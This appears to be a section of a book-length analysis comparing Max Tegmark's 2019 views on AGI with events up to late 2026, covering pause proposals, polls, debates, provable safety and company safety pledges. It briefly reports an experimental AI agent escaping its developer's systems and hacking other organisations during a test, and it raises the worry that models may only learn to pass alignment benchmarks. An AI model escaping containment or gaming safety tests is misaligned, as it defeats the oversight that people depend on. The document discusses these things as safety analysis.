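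The signatories wanted different things. In the press release, Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry says there is no need for superintelligence. Tegmark said in the debate that he had asked the first signatories for their reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was worried about national security, and religious leaders were worried about human dignity. Others did not want workers to depend on handouts from a government or a technology company. The signatories can agree that nobody should race to build superintelligence, but they may well disagree about when to lift the ban.

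The table compares the two demands.

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | No fixed period |
| What ends it | The labs use the time to agree on safety protocols | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in |
| Who enforces it | The labs themselves, or governments if the labs refuse | Not stated |

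The 2025 demand lasts longer but covers much less. The letter asked companies to stop what they were already doing, whereas the statement would let them keep improving their models until one came close to superintelligence. The statement does not say how anyone would recognise that point, or who would decide that scientists agreed.

### What the poll measured

FLI released a US poll with the statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the survey firm Bryson Gillette, covers 2,000 adults who answered online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought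 superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports three headline figures, which come from different questions. Only 5% of respondents wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible", 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development.

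The press release describes the 64% as people who want scientists to agree on safety first, but this figure includes the 30% who said "never", so only about a third of respondents chose the conditional position that FLI was promoting. The 73% is also less specific than it looks, because respondents could support several approaches, and regulating AI like software was nearly as popular as regulating it like medicines.

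Tegmark, then FLI's president, went further than the institute's summary when he said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He got this number by subtracting the 5% from 100%, but the remainder includes people content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and others with no clear position. He could have made his point with the 64%, because the poll does show that most Americans were wary of superhuman AI. Respondents who knew more about current AI were more worried about superhuman AI.

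### The debate with Dean Ball

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the statement could not become a sensible law. He debated it with Tegmark on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*. Ball's first objection was that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and any definition would also cover things people want. He imagined a future model that had solved the great open problems in mathematics, sped up many sciences and outperformed every human lawyer and programmer. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it inherently dangerous.

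His second objection was that scientists cannot find out through speculation alone whether a superintelligence is safe, so someone would have to build large parts of one. If the law allowed only an approved group to do this, that group would have a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. He also doubted that other countries would join the ban.

Tegmark replied that the law could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, without defining superintelligence. It could then require companies to show independent experts that a system was unlikely to cause those harms. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would have been a poor response, since the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators ask companies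 to test for all kinds of side effects and weigh them against the benefits.

Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, and few of them were American because the FDA had refused to approve it. The FDA's refusal is better evidence for checking products before they go on sale than Tegmark's version of the history.

Ball correctly pointed out that Tegmark was now defending a licensing system, not the ban in the statement. A licence to release a product would not require public buy-in. It also would not stop a company from building a superintelligence in its own data centre, where Tegmark thinks people could lose control of it. *The Hopium Wars* had covered that problem by applying the strictest standards to development, but in the debate Tegmark mostly spoke about what companies must show before they launch.

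Ball did not like licensing much better. He said aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific, testable facts about a plane's parts, not for proof that it won't crash, and nobody yet knows what the equivalent facts would be for a general-purpose AI. He also argued that a regulator with power over such a broad technology would attract every interest that felt threatened by AI. The regulator might begin by asking whether a model could take over the world and end up blocking a useful one because it would eliminate jobs. Ball preferred to let courts deal with harms as they arose and to base standards on experience.

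Ball admitted that this approach handles extreme risks badly. If someone used a model to start a pandemic, the damages could be many times what its maker could pay, leaving most victims without compensation. Tegmark added his old point that learning from accidents fails once a single accident may be the last, and he put superintelligence in the same class as hydrogen bombs. He offered to start with a single requirement, a quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government. Ball said he would not be worried by a law that stopped there, but he did not believe that such a law would stop there.

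Shapira thought Tegmark and Ball disagreed mainly about the probability of catastrophe. Ball put it at about 0.01%, a number he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark supported his own figure of over 90% with a calculation by his MIT group, in which a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in the most optimistic scenario. But the failure rate of one method is not the probability of disaster, since developers might find a better method or decide not to build the machine. And Ball's worries about regulators would remain even if he accepted a much higher risk, though he would have more reason to put up with bad regulation.

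### The cost of waiting

Tegmark told Ball that waiting twenty years for a safe superintelligence would be far better than rushing and bungling it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about the subject, has since argued that such a delay could also lose lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

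His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it now, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy compared with never launching it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom then allows the risk to fall as safety research advances. The best delay is usually short, often a few years at most, although it grows when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly.

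The same model can be applied to Tegmark's twenty-year wait. If people die at a constant rate of one in forty a year, about 39% of those alive today would die during the wait. When the present risk is below roughly 38%, they would lose more expected years of life to the delay than it could save, even if it removed the risk entirely, so on this model someone with Amodei's odds should reject it. At Tegmark's 90%, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 85%.

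The model counts only people who already exist. Tegmark has always cared about more than those people, and his 2019 chapter opens with the possibility that life could flourish for billions of years. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and even a long delay matters comparatively little. Bostrom himself showed in earlier work that very long delays can be worthwhile on that view.

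Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, drive research underground or require oppressive enforcement. A temporary pause might also become a "de facto permaban". This last danger is greater for the 2025 statement than for the 2023 letter, because the statement has no end date and both its conditions are vague. A determined minority of scientists could always deny that a consensus existed, and 30% of the public already say "never".

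Tegmark's best answer to the problem of people dying during a delay came before Bostrom's paper. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that AGI would be "worth the wait" even if it took another couple of decades, because tool AI could improve people's health in the meantime. If tool AI can cure most diseases, the delay would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's simplest model implies. It is unknown whether tool AI can also stop ageing, which accounts for most of the extra years of life in that model.

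Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, gives the best reply to the worry that a pause would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people will not forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. Grace was not answering Bostrom directly, but she has a point, because the profits that make a pause hard to start would also make it hard to maintain.

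### Tegmark's position in 2026

By July 2026, Tegmark could point to a real incident in which an experimental OpenAI agent broke out of the company's systems during an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other organisations. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he called the incident a "canary in the coal mine" and described such agents as an "alien type of being" with goals of their own. In 2017 he had said that machines taking control need not be a bad thing, but he now compared humanity's prospects to those of zoo animals caged by a smarter species.

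Tegmark still wanted companies to prove that their products were safe before releasing them, but that rule would not have stopped this agent, which OpenAI had not released. In the interview he also demanded a "red line" against recursive self-improvement, in which one model builds its successor with no human involved. The Asilomar principles had allowed this under strict controls. A ban would apply inside the laboratory, before any release, and would avoid Ball's problem of defining superintelligence. Regulators would still have to decide how much help from AI was too much, since developers already use AI to write the software for new models.

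That same month, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, urged the US government to support international efforts to develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. They wanted the option to slow development and did not ask anyone to stop immediately. Their request was therefore weaker than the 2023 letter, although many of them worked for the companies that had ignored that letter.

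President Trump was unpersuaded, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI is going to win" and that China had virtually no controls on the technology. Tegmark replied that whoever built superintelligence first would "lose and take the rest of the world with them". He again pointed to China's crackdown on its own companies, and added that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev had made nuclear deals without trusting each other. Their example is encouraging about trust, but both leaders already believed that a nuclear war would ruin them, and Trump did not yet believe the equivalent about AI.

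## How the 2019 expectations compare with events

Tegmark's 2019 chapter contains more advice than prediction, but the advice depends on what he expected from the technology and the people building it. He reported when experts thought AGI would arrive, wanted safety research finished before then, put some trust in principles that researchers and executives had signed, and explained why so few people discussed the danger. By December 2026 there was evidence on each of these points, though much stronger on some than others.

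### When AGI might arrive

Tegmark took the dates in the chapter from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) rather than making his own forecast. In that survey, experts thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2040 to 2050 and 90% likely by 2075. Tegmark writes that superintelligence would follow in "2 years (10%) to 30 years (75%)", which is easy to misread as a range. Respondents gave a 10% chance that it would follow within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

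Müller and Bostrom ran the survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied. The respondents were participants in conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek AI society, and 29 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom asked them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. People who attend AGI conferences probably take the idea more seriously than most, but the most-cited researchers gave a similar date, 2050, for the 50% chance.

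The survey's standard, AI that can do most human professions, is lower than the chapter's definition of AGI, which requires matching people at every cognitive task. However, many professions require physical work as well, which the chapter's definition does not. Respondents also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. Tegmark did not include that figure, although it would have supported his argument.

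Most forecasts made since 2019 give earlier dates for AGI. In AI Impacts' late-2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, down from 2060 in the survey a year earlier. But researchers who were asked when machines could fully take over every occupation gave 2116, which is hard to reconcile with the 2047 forecast, so the wording of the question evidently matters a great deal. By September 2023, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had fallen from many decades away to 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition.

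Tests of current systems are better evidence than any of these surveys. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* that AI agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks. That month METR (2026) also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

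By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time of this length changed by less than 10% however one analysed the data. The lengths themselves were much less certain, and a plausible error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

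Some people still doubt that AGI is close. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *The New Yorker* in August 2025 that making models bigger no longer improved them as much as it once had, and that companies were relying on refinements that would bring only gradual gains. Progress in software and mathematics has been rapid since then. A sceptic could make a stronger case from the poor judgement that METR saw in AI's open-ended research, since an AI that needs a person to tell it what is worth measuring can't yet do the whole of a researcher's job.

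It is too early to judge whether the survey's dates were right. The only one that has passed is 2022, by which the median respondent saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Respondents thought it probably would not arrive by then, and it did not. If it arrives in 2030, that will be earlier than their median date but well within the range they thought possible.

### Proving that a system is safe

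In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has long worked on the risks of autonomous machines, proposed a way to be safe even if researchers missed the chapter's "strict deadline" for aligning AI with human goals. They argue that people need not trust an AI's goals if they can prove what it is unable to do.

Their idea relies on the fact that a mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in the formal language MetaMath. A powerful AI that nobody trusts could therefore search for a proof, while a small program that people understand checks it.

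An AI would learn to do a task. People would write a specification, a precise statement of what the finished system must and must not do. AI would then write ordinary code for the task, along with a proof that the code meets the specification. Computer chips would run powerful software only if it came with a valid proof.

Addition is a small example. Suppose a neural network has learned to add binary numbers by reading them from right to left, one pair of digits at a time. Researchers who look inside it might find that it remembers only one thing from each position to the next, which is whether to carry a one. They can then replace the network with two rules. If *a* and *b* are the current digits and *c* is the carry, then

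- the answer's digit *s* is 1 if *a* + *b* + *c* is odd, and 0 otherwise;
- the new carry *c′* is 1 if *a* + *b* + *c* is at least 2, and 0 otherwise.

The specification requires the answer to equal the sum of the two numbers, however long they are. The proof begins by checking the eight possible combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. In each of them, *a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c′*.

Now let *A*, *B* and *S* be the values of the first *k* digits of the two numbers and of the answer, and suppose that

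*A* + *B* = *S* + 2ᵏ*c*.

This is true at the start, when everything is zero. The next pair of digits adds 2ᵏ(*a* + *b*) to the left side, and so the right side becomes

*S* + 2ᵏ(*a* + *b* + *c*) = (*S* + 2ᵏ*s*) + 2ᵏ⁺¹*c′*.

This is the same equation for *k* + 1 digits, so it holds for numbers of any length, with the last carry as the answer's leading digit. Testing could never establish this, because 64-bit numbers alone give 2¹²⁸ pairs to try.

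In 2024, Tegmark's MIT group built a program to automatically convert small neural networks into Python code. *Opening the AI Black Box*, by Eric Michaud and colleagues, reports that the program produced working code for 32 of 62 simple tasks, including binary addition.

The main objection is that very little in the real world is as easy to specify as addition. Tegmark and Omohundro mention "don't drive humanity extinct" as a complex requirement and suggest starting with easier ones, such as a guarantee that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But even that guarantee depends on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes. Researchers have broken into computers by reading one row of a memory chip so often that bits in the neighbouring row flip, and a valid proof about the software alone would not rule out this attack.

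Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence, had collected similar objections in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). One, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to hardware, with sensors that detect tampering. They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. This is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that people can write one about the real world. The theorem applies to a formal description, and an attacker can exploit anything the description leaves out.

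In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would soon become good at proving theorems. By late 2026, AI models were settling open research problems and writing proofs that a computer could check. The two also expected that powerful systems with safety proofs would generally not be neural networks, but nobody has turned a leading language model into verified code. They concede that an AI might need to reach AGI before it could convert everything it knows into code, in which case the method would come too late. Using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones would not require such proofs, but Tegmark's group found in a 2025 paper that this supervision would often fail when the stronger system was far more capable.

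### Where safety research stands

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute regularly grades AI companies. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and the institute averaged the experts' grades. The "existential safety" grade covers how well a company has prepared to control AI that might match or exceed people.

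| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

FLI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so low grades help its case. It also convened the panel, which includes Stuart Russell, whom it consulted on the 2023 letter. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and a panel chosen by the industry would surely have given higher grades. Still, the highest grade for existential safety was a D+, and more generous grading would not show that companies know how to control AGI.

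METR runs no such campaign, and its assessment of Anthropic was more reassuring, though only for the present. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026, mainly because they were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

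Tegmark said in 2019 that this kind of safety would not last. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, the next model may not be safe.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025), thought that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones, as he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. It is also unclear how reassuring good behaviour in tests should be. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

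AGI by Tegmark's definition has not clearly arrived, so it is too early to say that safety research has missed his deadline. But the work is unfinished, and even the companies' own researchers say so.

### Promises and delays

Tegmark credited the Asilomar principles with "real teeth" in his chapter. Some AI companies later went further and promised to stop in certain circumstances. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, committed the company to hold back if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

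In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a version that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that some companies had made theirs depend on what competitors did. Axios observed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

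A pledge that lapses when a competitor races ahead is of little use, because competition is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. One of the Asilomar principles asks developers to cooperate to avoid doing so. The companies also moved away from the spirit of another Asilomar goal, on autonomous weapons. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses, though Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons.

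But companies did slow down in the autumn of 2026. In September, Cotra noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents, and that a number of researchers and leaders in the industry now thought the risk of losing control was urgent enough to slow AI development soon. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also called for new rules for the industry.

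*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tegmark said in 2023 that a company could not realistically stop alone. Anthropic has since shown that it can manage a short delay, about a quarter as long as the pause he had asked for. The delay may achieve little by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), one of the group's researchers, thinks many years of slowdown are needed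 to make the risk very small. Because America's lead over China is much shorter, he argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

Anthropic's delay in November was also voluntary. The company had already given up the commitments that might have forced it to wait, and it can choose differently next time. That is a serious weakness if Tegmark is right about competition, because the pressure to carry on will be greatest when a rival is about to pull ahead.

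Amodei still has a reasonable case for voluntary action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic's good practices spread because job candidates who turn down other companies tell them why, and those companies then take an interest in the same practices. His evidence is mostly his own experience. A better example is his proposal that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps across the industry.

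Signatures and pledges clearly did not bind companies once honoring them required significant sacrifices. It is much less clear whether they had any effect, because nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved without them.

### The end of the silence

Later events partly contradict the chapter's explanation for the silence about AI risk. Tegmark blamed salaries, wishful thinking and the habit of ignoring threats that seem hopeless. But in May 2023, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They had as much money at stake as anyone, and they went on building more powerful systems.

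These executives understand the danger and have acknowledged it publicly under their own names, yet they continue to create it. Upton Sinclair's remark about salaries does not explain this, and neither does Tegmark's complaint in the chapter that spokesmen deny risks they privately admit.

Amodei writes that the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and that careful developers can make the risk very small. He thinks stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because AI will bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Fear of what a rival will do is the kind of trap Tegmark described in the chapter when he discussed autonomous weapons. This fear explains Amodei's conduct better than the chapter's remarks about silence.

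Part of the 2019 explanation still holds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Mistral's leaders still played down the risks, and that reassuring public statements from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' behavior. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, welcomed the chief executives' recent interest in slowing down but said they were still not telling people how urgent the danger was.

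These accounts are all difficult to test, because the public can see what executives say and do but not why. Tegmark may have been right about the silence of 2018 without foreseeing what would follow it. Salaries may also still matter in a subtler way. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion are paid by a company that depends on the belief that it can be.
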